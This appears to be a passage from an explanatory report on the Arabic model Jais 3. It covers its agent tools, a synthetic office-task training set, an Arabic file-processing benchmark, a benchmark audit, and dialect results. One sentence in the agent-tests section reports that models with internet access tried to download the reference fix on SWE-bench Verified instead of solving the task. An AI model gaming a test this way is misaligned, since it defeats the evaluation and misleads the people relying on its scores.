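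The order of the skills may also matter. *When Domains Interact* (2026) compared all six orders of three subjects, and models that learned mathematics before science consistently did better than those that learned science first. The Jais Team tried only one order, and starting with mathematics might have avoided the loss on GSM8K.

The team also trained each version only once, so a repeat with the same settings could give different results. The three evaluations measure only the variation in testing. The team tested the mixed version only at the end, so it may have had a similar dip and recovered. The team used the mixture for all six models as a practical default, but does not claim to have shown that training in sequence is worse. The comparison did not include the K2 Team's method of merging separately trained copies.

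## Using tools and producing documents and presentations in Arabic

Jais 3 got most of its skill with tools from K2 Horizon. The Jais Team added to it by including search records in continual pretraining and agent records in fine-tuning, but none of the reinforcement learning tasks involved software tools.

A language model can only write text, so a separate program, called the harness, has to act on what it writes. Before a task starts, the harness gives the model the name and purpose of each available tool and the information the tool needs. Suppose a user asks in Arabic how much a department spent on travel in March, and one of the tools reads spreadsheets. The model writes a call containing the tool's name, the file and the range of cells. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then either writes another call or answers the user.

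Jais 3 writes its tool calls in XML, a text format with labelled fields, and the server converts them to the format that OpenAI's service uses. The model can also use tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting models to other software. Whoever sets up the harness can require human approval for certain calls.

Language models' skill with tools in English doesn't fully carry over to Arabic. *Jais 3* cites a 2026 study by Kubrak and colleagues in which Llama 3.3, Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss called tools less accurately when prompted in Arabic than in English.

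Mistakes are also more likely in long tasks. If each of 40 calls had a 1% chance of an error that the model never corrected, only 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, of tasks would finish without such an error. An agent therefore has to check its results and fix any errors.

### From an Emirati meeting to a presentation

Li's example of the government meeting involves several programs and at least one person.

| Step | What does the work | What it depends on |
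|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the meeting | Jais Speech | A clear recording |
| Pick out the decisions | The language model | An accurate transcript |
| Assign follow-up work | The language model drafts the assignments, and other software sends them | Access to a staff directory and a task system |
| Prepare the presentation | The language model writes code that builds the slides | A place to run code, and a library for making slides |
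| Approve the results | An employee | Knowledge of what the meeting decided |

Once the language model has the transcript, picking out the decisions is the only step it can do without other software. If Jais Speech drops the "not" from "we will not renew the contract", the model will probably list a decision to renew it, and the assignments and slides will repeat the mistake. The best time for an employee to check is therefore when the list of decisions is ready, before the software sends anything to the teams.

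The developers' agent tests start from written requests, and the requests in the Arabic office test are in MSA. The tests therefore don't measure how well Jais 3 would work from an imperfect transcript of Emirati speech.

### Learning from records of completed work

Most of the agent records used in fine-tuning are Arabic translations. The Jais Team also made a smaller set from real Arabic office files. MiniMax-M3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company MiniMax, read each candidate file in full and kept those it graded excellent or good. It then wrote tasks in MSA, each with a professional role, a business situation and a named file to deliver.

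| Type of task | Records | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | 3,881 | Uses the file as a reference for a new spreadsheet, document or presentation |
| Editing | 3,791 | Revises the file or converts it to another format |
| Extraction | 1,228 | Turns the contents into a memo, summary, ranking or table |

One copy of MiniMax-M3 carried out each task with a command line, Python, file tools and web search. A second copy played the user, checking the work against marking criteria that the first could not see and asking for corrections in up to two rounds. About 7,900 of the 8,900 records include both rounds, so either the first version seldom met the criteria or the simulated user judged strictly. The median record has 40 tool calls. More than half of the records produced an Excel workbook, and 1,992 produced a PowerPoint presentation.

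These figures describe a larger set than the one Jais 3 trained on. The final fine-tuning run used 2,180 records from an earlier build, made by the same method. These records came to 0.16 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the fine-tuning data.

MiniMax-M3 chose the files, wrote the tasks and criteria, did the work and reviewed it. If it misread an Arabic term in a source file, the simulated user would probably accept the result. The team had been more careful with its fine-tuning conversations, requiring approval from two models by different developers.

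The team used the search records earlier, in continual pretraining. In about 85,000 records, an agent searches a bilingual Wikipedia index to answer factual questions that the model had got wrong. Such records train a model to look up facts it hasn't learned. The agent wrote only 17% of the tokens, and the rest are retrieved passages. The team removed 305 records in which the agent was stuck repeating a tool call.

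### What can go wrong in an Arabic file

Arabic letters change shape according to their neighbours. The letter ع is written عـ at the start of a word, ـعـ in the middle and ـع at the end. A file normally stores the same letter code in all these positions, and the program that displays the text chooses the shape, a step called shaping. Some software for making PDFs skips this step, so the name محمد (Muhammad) comes out as four separate letters, م ح م د.

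Arabic runs from right to left, but numbers and English words within it run from left to right. Software that gets the direction wrong can print a word's letters in reverse order or move a number to the wrong end of a sentence. Aligning a paragraph to the right doesn't fix this, because alignment and reading direction are separate settings. The layout has to run from right to left too, so the first column of an Arabic spreadsheet should be on the right, and a timeline on a slide should normally start there.

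Reading a PDF can be as difficult as making one. A PDF mainly records which shapes to draw and where, so a program that extracts the text has to work out the order of the letters and may return them backwards. It may also return special codes for the joined shapes instead of the ordinary letter codes, and then a search for محمد finds nothing. A scanned page contains no text until another program recognises the letters in the image.

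Jais 3 works only with text, so it cannot look at a finished slide. It can use code to check that a paragraph is set to run from right to left. A heading that overlaps a chart is harder to detect that way, so someone should open the file and check it before sharing it.

### The Arabic office test

The Jais Team built its Arabic File-Processing Benchmark to test this kind of work. It has 220 tasks, five for each of 44 occupations, and the tasks are set across all 22 member states of the Arab League. The design follows GDPval, a test of professional work in English, but the tasks are new and use original public documents from Arab institutions. Of the 320 input files, 297 are PDFs. The tasks require 332 output files, including 134 spreadsheets, 109 Word documents and 29 presentations.

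In one task, the agent acts as a data journalist at a Moroccan newspaper and receives a three-page official statement listing 41 grants to film festivals. It has to put the grants into a spreadsheet, check them against the stated total of 25,970,000 dirhams and analyse how the money is distributed among cities. It must then write a memo of 600–800 words advising the editor-in-chief whether to run the story. The memo has to separate the statement's contents from the agent's calculations and end with four questions to verify.

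The agent can run code and has up to 250 turns. When it delivers its files, a language model marks them against a list of criteria, typically about 30 per task. In the journalism task, one criterion gives 4 points if the spreadsheet has exactly one record for each grant. Another gives 2 points if every record cites the correct page. Some tasks also have penalties for serious errors. The score for a task is

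(points earned − penalties) / total points available,

and the agent passes if this is above 0.75. With 60 points available, an agent that earns 50 and loses 4 scores 46/60 = 0.77 and passes. A pass can therefore include a mistake that an employer would want corrected.

The table shows the percentage of tasks passed, beside the same measure for GDPval. The developers ran both tests.

| Model | Arabic office test | GDPval |
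|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 3.7B | 38.6% | 54.5% |
| Jais 3 7B | 45.5% | 60.5% |
| Jais 3 32B | 71.8% | 75.5% |
| Jais 3 36B | 52.3% | 67.7% |
| Jais 3 375B | 64.1% | 73.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 49.5% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.6% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 82.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 77.7% |

The largest Jais 3 model passed 141 of the 220 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 212. Li acknowledged to Khaleej Times that the leading closed models are still better at working through Arabic documents and files. Two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, one with 27 billion parameters, are also ahead of Jais 3.

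The small Jais 3 models are far ahead of their open rivals. No other model in the 4B and 7B groups passed more than 0.9% of the Arabic tasks or 19.1% of the GDPval tasks. Part of that lead may come from practice with this format, since the Jais Team also modelled its training tasks on GDPval. The Qwen models in these groups are also from the older 3.5 generation.

The 375B model did worse than both the 32B and the K2 Horizon model it started from, which passed 69.1% of the tasks. The Jais Team suggests that the largest model had little to learn from MiniMax-M3's records because it was already better at this work. But the 32B also ended up far above MiniMax-M3. The 375B also scored lower than K2 Horizon on three English agent tests, so the adaptation may have weakened its agent skills more generally. With only 220 tasks, the margin of error on each score is about six points, so chance could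 account for some of the drop. For Arabic office work, the 32B still looks like the better choice, since it scored higher and needs less than a tenth of the memory for its weights.

The Jais Team concludes that file work is harder in Arabic than in English for almost all models, because 18 of the 21 models that scored above zero on either test did worse in Arabic. However, the two tests contain different tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly 19 points higher on the Arabic test, which has deliberately short input files. The Arabic tasks may be easier than the English ones for a model that can handle the language and the files.

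The developers have not released the test, so outsiders cannot repeat it. They don't name the model that grades the files or say whether it is given the finished pages or only their text, which matters for judging layout. They also don't count the failures caused by letter shaping, text direction or PDF reading, so much of the gap between Jais 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol could come from ordinary mistakes, such as failing to reconcile figures from two documents.

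### Other agent tests

The Jais Team ran nine more agent tests on the five larger models. Only the first is in Arabic.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-v2-LILT | Answer questions that need several steps of web search and reading | 165 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete jobs on a Linux command line | 89 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 500 |
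| τ³-Bench Banking | Serve a simulated bank customer while following the bank's policy | 97 |
| MCPMark | Work in Notion, GitHub, a file system, a database and a web browser | 127 |
| APEX-Agents | Complete long tasks in banking, consulting and law, meeting every criterion | 420 |
| WildClawBench | Complete open-ended tasks with many tools | 29 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find obscure answers in a fixed set of 100,195 documents | 830 |
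| BrowseComp | Find obscure answers on the open web | 1,266 |

The scores are percentages, with Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

| Test | 3.7B | 7B | 32B | 36B | 375B | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA-v2-LILT | 45.5 | 44.9 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 57.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 41.2 | 46.4 | 63.7 | 67.3 | 73.8 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.0 | 70.2 | 72.4 | 72.8 | 70.2 | 73.5 | 77.4 |
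| τ³-Bench Banking | 27.8 | 24.8 | 22.3 | 23.3 | 29.9 | 48.0 | 44.3 |
| MCPMark | 30.7 | 49.6 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 68.5 | 49.6 | 92.9 |
| APEX-Agents | 16.7 | 21.7 | 25.2 | 23.6 | 18.6 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| WildClawBench | 40.9 | 38.9 | 42.0 | 40.3 | 50.4 | 52.1 | 65.6 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 64.8 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 71.8 | – | 53.0 | – |
| BrowseComp | – | – | – | – | 72.6 | – | 90.4 |

The 3.7B and 7B Jais 3 models beat every open rival in their size groups on all the tests they were given. At 32B and above, the Qwen3.8 models lead on most tests, though Jais 3 is clearly better at searching a fixed collection and, at 32B and 36B, at tasks that use MCP. WildClawBench is too small for differences of a few points to be meaningful, and the BrowseComp scores are only roughly comparable because the models used different harnesses.

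The team ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access. When models had access, they tried to download the developers' fix at the start of a task instead of writing one.

The adaptation to Arabic preserved most of K2 Horizon's agent skills in the models up to 36B. Of 38 scores the team could compare, 21 rose, 9 stayed about the same and 8 fell. The 3.7B model lost 11.0 points on MCPMark, and the 36B model lost 10.7 on WildClawBench. At 375B, four of seven scores fell and none rose.

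Reinforcement learning raised 34 of 41 scores even though it included no agent tasks. The Jais Team says this is because rewarding code that passes every test also helped with programming tasks, and because fewer repetition loops meant fewer stalled tasks. It did not check this by training a version without those rewards.

### Use in government

The most obvious use for Jais 3 is in the UAE's plan to bring agents into half of its federal government. Li's meeting shows what a government employee could do with the model, but it doesn't describe a system already in use.

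Government bodies were among the named users of the first Jais model. MBZUAI's *Meet “Jais”, The World’s Most Advanced Arabic Large Language Model* lists the UAE's foreign and industry ministries and Abu Dhabi's health department among the launch partners. In July 2026, Inception42 launched Seraj, another Arabic model for governments and companies, which it developed with Microsoft, according to Aletihad's *Inception42 launches Seraj to advance Arabic AI for government, enterprise applications* (2026). A ministry that buys an Arabic agent from Inception42 may therefore not be using Jais 3.

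Of these tests, the banking one is probably most like work at a public service counter, because the agent has to question a customer, find the relevant rule and take the right action. The 375B model succeeded in 29.9% of attempts, and no model in the comparison reached 50%. The developers advise against relying on Jais 3 for medical, legal, financial or safety-critical decisions without human oversight. Based on these results, an office could reasonably use Jais 3 to draft minutes and spreadsheets for an employee to check, but should not let it decide benefit claims.

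## How the Arabic tests were chosen, corrected and scored

Besides the office test, the Jais Team measured its models' Arabic with 25 benchmarks, on subjects from school exams and UAE law to poetry, cooking and dialect translation. Other researchers had published most of them. The team changed how models answer, removed thousands of faulty questions and added several tests of its own.

The number of benchmarks given at launch was 24, but *Jais 3* lists 25 and tracks 28 scores in its section on reinforcement learning. The list comes to 24 if the two tests of converting between Arabic script and Arabizi are counted as one, and the 28 scores probably include separate ones for parts of some benchmarks. The difference is too small to matter for the results.

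### Why the older way of scoring no longer fits

On most Arabic leaderboards, such as the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, the model does not write an answer. The scoring program gives it a multiple-choice question and looks up how probable the model finds each option as the next piece of text. If an option consists of the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, its score is

log *p*(*t*₁) + log *p*(*t*₂) + … + log *p*(*t*ₙ),

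where each probability takes into account the question and the tokens before it. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. This is fast, and it works even with a model that has only been through pretraining and can't follow instructions.

A reasoning model rarely begins with its answer. Suppose it gives a 99% probability to the marker that opens its reasoning trace, 0.4% to "A" and 0.2% to "B". The program records A, even though the model has not yet worked on the question and might have chosen B after doing so.

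The problem is worst for questions that take several steps. One benchmark asks how Islamic law divides an estate. For example, if a man leaves a wife, his mother and a son, the wife receives 1/8, the mother 1/6 and the son the remaining 17/24. The 32B model chose the right division for 95.9% of these questions with a reasoning trace and 60.5% without one.

### Free answers marked by a second model

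The team therefore had every model write out its answer, using the model's own chat format and the settings its developer recommends. Written answers are harder to mark, because a correct one may be "B", "The answer is Rabat" or a page of reasoning that ends in Rabat, and a program built for one fixed format will miss some of these. For most of the tests, a judge model finds the final answer wherever it appears and compares it with the reference answer. Programs mark the instruction-following tests and the Arabic school arithmetic problems.

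*BALSAM* (2025), a platform for testing Arabic models, had already used a judge model to grade each answer against a reference. It also uses a prompt to extract the answer from the model's text, keeping only the first if there are several. A model that wrote "15, or rather 32" could therefore lose the mark even if 32 was correct.

The Jais Team used open-weight judges at temperature 0, with reasoning switched off, so that others can repeat the marking. If a model's answer is empty, the judge reads the last 2,000 characters of the model's reasoning trace instead, so a model can get credit for an answer that a user would never see. If the judge's verdict is unreadable, the program normally counts the answer as incorrect or not attempted.

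### Finding the faulty questions

Better marking cannot correct errors in the answer key. ArabicMMLU, a large collection of school and university exam questions, gives 15 as the number of NATO members. That was correct from 1955 to 1982, but the alliance now has 32, so a model with up-to-date information loses a point.

Translation causes other faults. In one arithmetic problem, a child copies out the alphabet five times, and the model has to calculate how many letters she writes. The answer key gives 130, which is 5 × 26, but the Arabic alphabet has 28 letters, so an Arabic reader would reasonably answer 140.

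To find such questions, the team collected every question that at least one of several strong models got wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then each examined every collected question, its options and its answer key. They rated a fault as solvable if one answer was still clearly correct and agreed with the key, and as significant if it prevented reliable answering or scoring. The team removed a question only if all three models found a significant fault, although they did not have to agree on what the fault was.

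The audit covered 14 of the 25 benchmarks. The team counts these 14 as 15 sets because one has two parts. The table shows some of the sets.

| Test set | Subject | Questions | Removed | Share | Most common place of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAraBench | Medicine | 4,927 | 896 | 18.2% | Answer key |
| QIAS, inheritance | Islamic inheritance law | 1,000 | 102 | 10.2% | Options |
| Dialectal-Arabic-MMLU | General knowledge in five dialects | 15,675 | 935 | 6.0% | Answer key |
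| ArabicMMLU | School and university exams | 14,455 | 765 | 5.3% | Answer key |
| ArabCulture | Everyday customs | 3,482 | 73 | 2.1% | Question |
| Arabic GSM8K | School arithmetic | 1,319 | 13 | 1.0% | Question |
| All 15 sets | | 69,168 | 3,634 | 5.3% | Answer key |

An overall error rate of 5.3% is plausible. An earlier study that *Jais 3* cites estimated that 6.49% of the questions in the English MMLU contain errors, and ArabicMMLU's own developers say that wrong answer keys limit the achievable score to about 96%.

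The audit can miss a wrong key if every strong model gives the same wrong answer, because that question is never sent to the three judges. If all the models in the first step had answered that NATO has 15 members, the question would have stayed in the test.

The judges could also all make the same mistake and remove a sound question. This seems most likely where they lack information about local customs, but the team removed only 0.6–2.1% of the questions in the three culture tests. The medical test is more worrying because the judges rejected almost a fifth of its questions. Arabic speakers reviewed a random sample of the removed questions, but *Jais 3* gives neither the size of the sample nor the result, and does not mention a review by doctors. In QIMMA, an earlier audit of 14 Arabic benchmarks, native speakers reviewed the questions that models had flagged, and the audit removed at most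 3.1% of any benchmark. The two audits covered different collections, so the comparison is rough.

### How the audit changed the scores

Removing the faulty questions raised the medical scores by an average of 9.3 points. On each of the other tests that lost at least 20 questions, the average gain was between 1 and just over 3 points.

The audit raised the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. In medicine, the 375B Jais 3 model rose from 75.8% (about 3,734 of 4,927 questions) to 89.5% (about 3,608 of 4,031). It had therefore matched the answer key on only about 126 of the 896 removed questions, or 14%. The same calculation gives 26% for Hala-1.2B, a small Arabic model, which is about what it would get by guessing among four options. A model that knows the right answer loses a point when the key is wrong, while a model that guesses sometimes gains one, so Hala-1.2B's score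 rose by only 1.1 points.

The Jais Team says the audit left the rankings essentially unchanged, and its figures support this, apart from a few very close results. On ArabCulture, for example, the 375B model was 0.06 points behind Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next before the audit and 0.06 points ahead afterwards. The audit also widened the 7B model's lead over Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on inheritance law, from 8.6 to 14.0 points.

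### The new tests

The team added five tests for skills that it thought existing Arabic benchmarks covered poorly, in addition to the office test.

| Test | Questions | Source | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraIFBench | 1,000 | Real requests to a chatbot | Answer while obeying one or two constraints |
| Grammatical analysis | 1,446 | Arabic sentences | Choose the role of a marked word |
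| Vowel marks | 1,344 | Arabic sentences | Choose the right reading of a marked word |
| AA-LCR-Ar | 100 | Translated from English | Combine evidence from about 100,000 tokens of documents |
| SimpleQA-Verified-Ar | 1,000 | Translated from English | Give a short fact or decline to answer |

One sample question from AraIFBench is whether artificial intelligence will be a danger to humans. The answer must contain exactly 12 words and exactly three Arabic commas, which curve the opposite way from Latin ones. A program checks both constraints, and the model passes only if its answer meets both.

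The constraints vary greatly in difficulty. Qwen3-8B, an older open model, met 65.8% of those on script, digits and punctuation, 15.6% of those on word forms, and 8.2% of those on sequences, such as starting each sentence with the last word of the previous one. Jais 3 has an advantage on this test because its reinforcement learning used the same checking programs.

In the sample question on grammatical analysis, the marked noun opens the sentence, and the verb after it has an attached pronoun that refers back to the noun. المتحف يزوره الناس ("the museum, people visit it") has the same structure. In Arabic grammar, the museum is the *mubtada'*, the subject of a sentence that begins with a noun, and "people visit it" is its predicate. An English speaker might call the museum the object, since people visit it. The wrong options in the sample include the subject of a verb and the predicate.

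The sample question on vowel marks uses the word تحول, followed by "to a tropical storm". Depending on its vowels, the word can be *taḥawwal* ("turned"), *taḥawwul* ("a change") or *tuḥawwil* ("converts"), and only the first fits the sentence. The test does not cover case endings, which are often the hardest part. In 41% of its questions, included as controls, the marked word is not ambiguous.

Two Arabic experts independently reviewed 1,500 candidate questions for each of these two tests, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on more than 99% of the questions. They accepted nearly all the grammar questions, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was still 0.93 for grammar and 0.97 for vowel marks.

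A high score on the new test is poor evidence that a model can add vowel marks to a textbook without supervision, because choosing among four options is easier than writing the answer. The 3.7B model scored 92% on the two tests together, but in the experiment on the order of reinforcement learning tasks, the version trained on mixed tasks got every vowel mark right in only 35% of passages.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra translated the documents for AA-LCR-Ar in pieces of up to 20,000 tokens. It may have translated the same term differently in different pieces, which would make it harder to connect evidence across pieces. Gemma 4 translated the questions and answers for SimpleQA-Verified-Ar, and people checked all of them.

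Li told Khaleej Times that testing whether a model really understands Arabic requires questions originally written in Arabic, including regional exams and dialect material. ArabicMMLU and the two grammar tests meet that standard. The translated tests are useful for measuring reasoning and factual knowledge, but they contain little that is specific to Arab countries.

### Judges that also wrote training data

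The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 generated about 741,000 of the translation and transliteration examples in Jais 3's fine-tuning data. It is also one of the models that Jais 3 is compared with in the tests, and it judges the dialect translations. A smaller Gemma 4 model judges transliteration and two-turn conversations.

Jais 3 was trained on translations by Gemma, which is also the judge. This matters little when the judge only checks whether an answer names the same option as the key. In the translation test, however, Gemma gives marks from 1 to 5 for meaning, dialect and fluency without a human translation for comparison. If its marks favour its own style of phrasing, both Gemma and Jais 3 may score too high relative to the other models.

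The marking instructions guard against the preference for MSA that Jon and colleagues found in the COMET program. A translation that is mostly MSA when the task requires a dialect can get at most 2 out of 5 for dialect and 3 overall.

*Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing* (2026) notes that judge models can differ in strictness and in the qualities they reward, and that using several makes the results more stable. The Jais Team used several judges in the audit but a single judge to score each test.

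The most direct way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with people's. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) does this by giving the judge an expert's marking criteria but not the expert's verdicts. The Jais Team doesn't give a rate of agreement with human markers in its description of its Arabic scoring. Publishing this rate for each dialect would make the translation scores much more convincing.

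### How much the scores vary

At the recommended settings, models choose tokens partly at random, so the same model can score differently each time. The team ran each Jais 3 model three times on most of the Arabic tests. Almost 90% of the results had a standard deviation below one point. The long-document test varied most, with an average standard deviation of 3.1 points, while large tests such as ArabicMMLU averaged 0.2 or less.

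These figures leave out the uncertainty that comes from having few questions, because every run uses the same ones. If a model's true success rate is *p* and the test has *n* questions, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.75 × 0.25/100) = 0.043

for a model that answers 75% of 100 questions correctly. On the long-document test, a lead of four points could therefore easily disappear with a different set of questions.

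Even on a large test, a narrow lead can depend on the run. In the main comparison, the 3.7B model scores 0.08 points higher than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B in medicine, but its average over three runs is 0.89 points below Qwen's score. Qwen's average might also be lower than its score in that comparison, so it is fair to call the result a tie.

### What outsiders can check

Developers who choose the tests can favour their own model even if they report every score honestly. The Jais Team took 200 questions on UAE law from *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2026), a leaderboard that also covers finance. The team left the finance questions out of its main comparison and used them only in its experiment on the order of reinforcement learning tasks.

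The team published the corrected tests, the scoring code and the judges' instructions. It also published a file of the discarded questions with all three judges' verdicts, reasons and suggested corrections, so readers can check whether the audit removed any sound questions.

The team could not publish the discarded questions and options for five of the benchmarks because of access restrictions or a missing licence. Two of the five are the medical and inheritance tests, which lost the largest shares of their questions. Anyone who wants to check the 896 questions removed from the medical test must first get the original benchmark and match the item numbers.

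Publishing a test also makes it easier for later models to train on the answers. AraGen, a leaderboard the developers used for *Jais 2*, keeps its current questions private and publishes them only after replacing them. Mai and colleagues' leaderboard instead records every request and response, so readers can see exactly what a model wrote.

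## Test results in Arabic, dialects, English and factual accuracy

Adapting K2 Horizon to Arabic raised the 7B model's average score on the developers' Arabic tests from 56.4 to 79.6 out of 100, according to Gulf News. *Jais 3* reports gains of 9 to 35 points across the six model sizes. These gains reflect the whole adaptation, from continual pretraining to reinforcement learning. The developers ran the tests themselves, after choosing and correcting them.

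### Arabic scores by model size

Jais 3's lead over rival models is large at small sizes and disappears at 32B. The table gives the developers' results in percent, with every model in its reasoning mode. The first column is a plain average of 24 of their Arabic scores. It leaves out the factual accuracy tests, the long-document test (which was not run on the 0.9B model) and school arithmetic, where the scoring looks doubtful. The average in the launch announcement covers a different set of tests.

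| Model | Average of 24 Arabic scores | Arabic exams (ArabicMMLU) | Arabic instructions (AraIFBench) | Arabic poetry | English knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 0.9B | 71.5 | 70.4 | 91.1 | 59.3 | 54.9 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 51.7 | 63.1 | 33.1 | 43.6 | 66.7 | 32.5 |
| Jais 3 3.7B | 81.8 | 83.3 | 92.6 | 66.2 | 78.0 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 67.8 | 75.2 | 53.7 | 50.9 | 78.8 | 67.9 |
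| Jais 3 7B | 83.3 | 85.2 | 91.6 | 69.4 | 79.4 | 90.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 66.2 | 81.0 | 77.9 |
| Jais 3 32B | 87.5 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 71.8 | 84.5 | 99.2 |
| Jais 3 36B | 86.6 | 87.7 | 92.0 | 71.5 | 83.7 | 96.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 | 89.5 | 80.8 | 72.6 | 86.9 | 85.0 |
| Jais 3 375B | 88.3 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 73.2 | 83.5 | 97.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.4 | 89.1 | 75.1 | 69.3 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
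| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 63.1 | 84.0 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.4 | 95.6 | 81.4 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.9 | 93.9 | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.9 | 100.0 |

The Jais Team writes that Jais 3 "leads or matches" the best open models in Arabic at every size. It leads by about 20 points at 0.9B and about 14 points at 3.7B. At 7B it is 0.7 points ahead of Google's Gemma 4 12B, which has nearly twice as many parameters. Almost all of that 0.7-point lead comes from AraIFBench, and the team trained Jais 3 with that test's own checking programs. The two models are nearly tied on the other 23 scores.

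Gemma 4 31B has a higher average than Jais 3 32B and is ahead on 18 of the 24 scores. Most of the gaps are under three points, so "matches" is fair. But the announcement said that the 32B model had the highest Arabic average among open models of its size, and Koshy said that Jais 3 led in Arabic at every size. The published scores support these claims only if the average gives credit for declining to answer factual questions, which Jais 3 does far more often than Gemma.

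The 375B model leads the open models in its size group, but its average is no higher than Gemma 4 31B's and only 0.7 points above the 32B Jais 3's. For most Arabic work, that gain would hardly justify using eleven times the memory.

The 375B model's score on Arabic school arithmetic is also doubtful. It averaged 87.5% over three runs, below the 3.7B model's 91.6%, but scored 92.9% in low-thinking mode and 97.3% on the English version of the test. A program marks the Arabic answers, while a judge model marks the English ones. The 375B model probably gave some correct answers in a form the program did not recognise.

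Most of these results depend on the written reasoning trace. In low-thinking mode, the 7B's average over the same 24 scores falls from 83.3 to 74.9, while Gemma 4 12B at its lowest reasoning setting falls only to 77.4 and takes the lead. The 7B's AraIFBench score drops from 91.6% to 46.5%. Reinforcement learning used only high-thinking mode, and much of what the model learned about obeying Arabic constraints seems not to carry over to low-thinking mode. The 375B model's score on long Arabic documents drops from 77% to 25%.

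### Comparison with closed models

The results support the claim that the 375B model is competitive with Claude Sonnet 5. On 26 Arabic scores, including arithmetic and long documents, Jais 3 is higher on 13, lower on 9 and tied on 4. About two thirds of its lead in average score comes from AraIFBench, but the two models are still close without that test.

Claude Sonnet 5 is the weakest of the three closed models in the comparison. The other two, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, average about three points more than the 375B Jais 3. Their lead is largest in poetry, where the model has to choose the right interpretation of poems from 12 historical eras. The 375B Jais 3 gets 73.2% of these right, and all three closed models get at least 84%.

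The gap is smaller for everyday customs in 13 Arab countries, with Jais 3 scoring 89.8% and Gemini 95.7%. On Alyah, a test of Emirati culture and dialect written by researchers in Abu Dhabi, Jais 3 and Claude Sonnet 5 both score 87.6%, while Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol score about 93%. Jais 3 is better at checking whether a statement really comes from the Qur'an or hadith, scoring 82.3% against 72.3% for Gemini and 74.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although that test has only 231 questions after the audit.

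These results fit Li's comment to Khaleej Times that closed models still lead on cultural knowledge and agent work. The announcement said the largest Jais 3 model led open models on agent tasks, but in the technical report Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beats it on eight of ten tasks.

### Understanding dialects

Li also called dialects "the hardest frontier for every model". The Jais Team tested them in five ways, two of which involve Arabizi.

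| Task | Jais 3 7B | Gemma 4 12B | Jais 3 375B | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the variety of Arabic in a tweet | 69.0 | 62.1 | 71.1 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| Answer exam-style questions in five dialects | 83.6 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 88.5 | 93.9 |
| Translate between English, MSA and eight dialects | 90.6 | 89.5 | 91.9 | 87.0 | 92.0 |
| Convert Egyptian to and from Arabizi | 77.0 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 90.1 |
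| Convert Moroccan to and from Arabizi | 79.1 | 94.7 | 96.1 | 93.8 | 97.0 |

Identifying dialects is one of Jais 3's strengths. The model has to label text as MSA or one of ten regional varieties, and even the 0.9B model gets 65.9% right, more than Claude Sonnet 5. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 74.3%, beats the 375B model. The remaining errors are partly due to short tweets, which may contain no word specific to one region.

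The exam-style questions come from *DialectalArabicMMLU* (Altakrori, Habash and colleagues, 2025), the study of 19 open models that Khaleej Times described. Native or near-native speakers translated each of 3,135 English questions on 32 subjects, from algebra to nutrition, into Egyptian, Moroccan, Saudi, Syrian and Emirati Arabic. A second person reviewed the translations, and a third settled disagreements. Because the questions are the same in every variety, a difference in scores is due to the language. Two of the researchers, Abed Alhakim Freihat and Preslav Nakov, also worked on Jais 3.

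The table shows the average accuracy of the 19 models, which had between 1 and 13 billion parameters. Random guessing would give 25%. The last column shows how much each dialect version's vocabulary overlaps with the MSA version's, from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical vocabulary).

| Variety | Average accuracy | Word overlap with MSA |
|---|---|---|
| English | 62.8% | – |
| MSA | 51.9% | – |
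| Emirati | 49.8% | 0.61 |
| Egyptian | 48.9% | 0.59 |
| Saudi | 48.2% | 0.70 |
| Syrian | 46.6% | 0.51 |
| Moroccan | 45.0% | 0.41 |

The models scored about 11 points lower in MSA than in English, and another 2 to 7 points lower in the dialects. Moroccan, the furthest from MSA in vocabulary, was the hardest. The Emirati score may be too high because that translation leaned towards Saudi words and was the weakest in the first quality check, though the translators later revised it. Technical questions are also closer to MSA than everyday talk is, so the gap between MSA and the dialects could well be larger in ordinary conversation.

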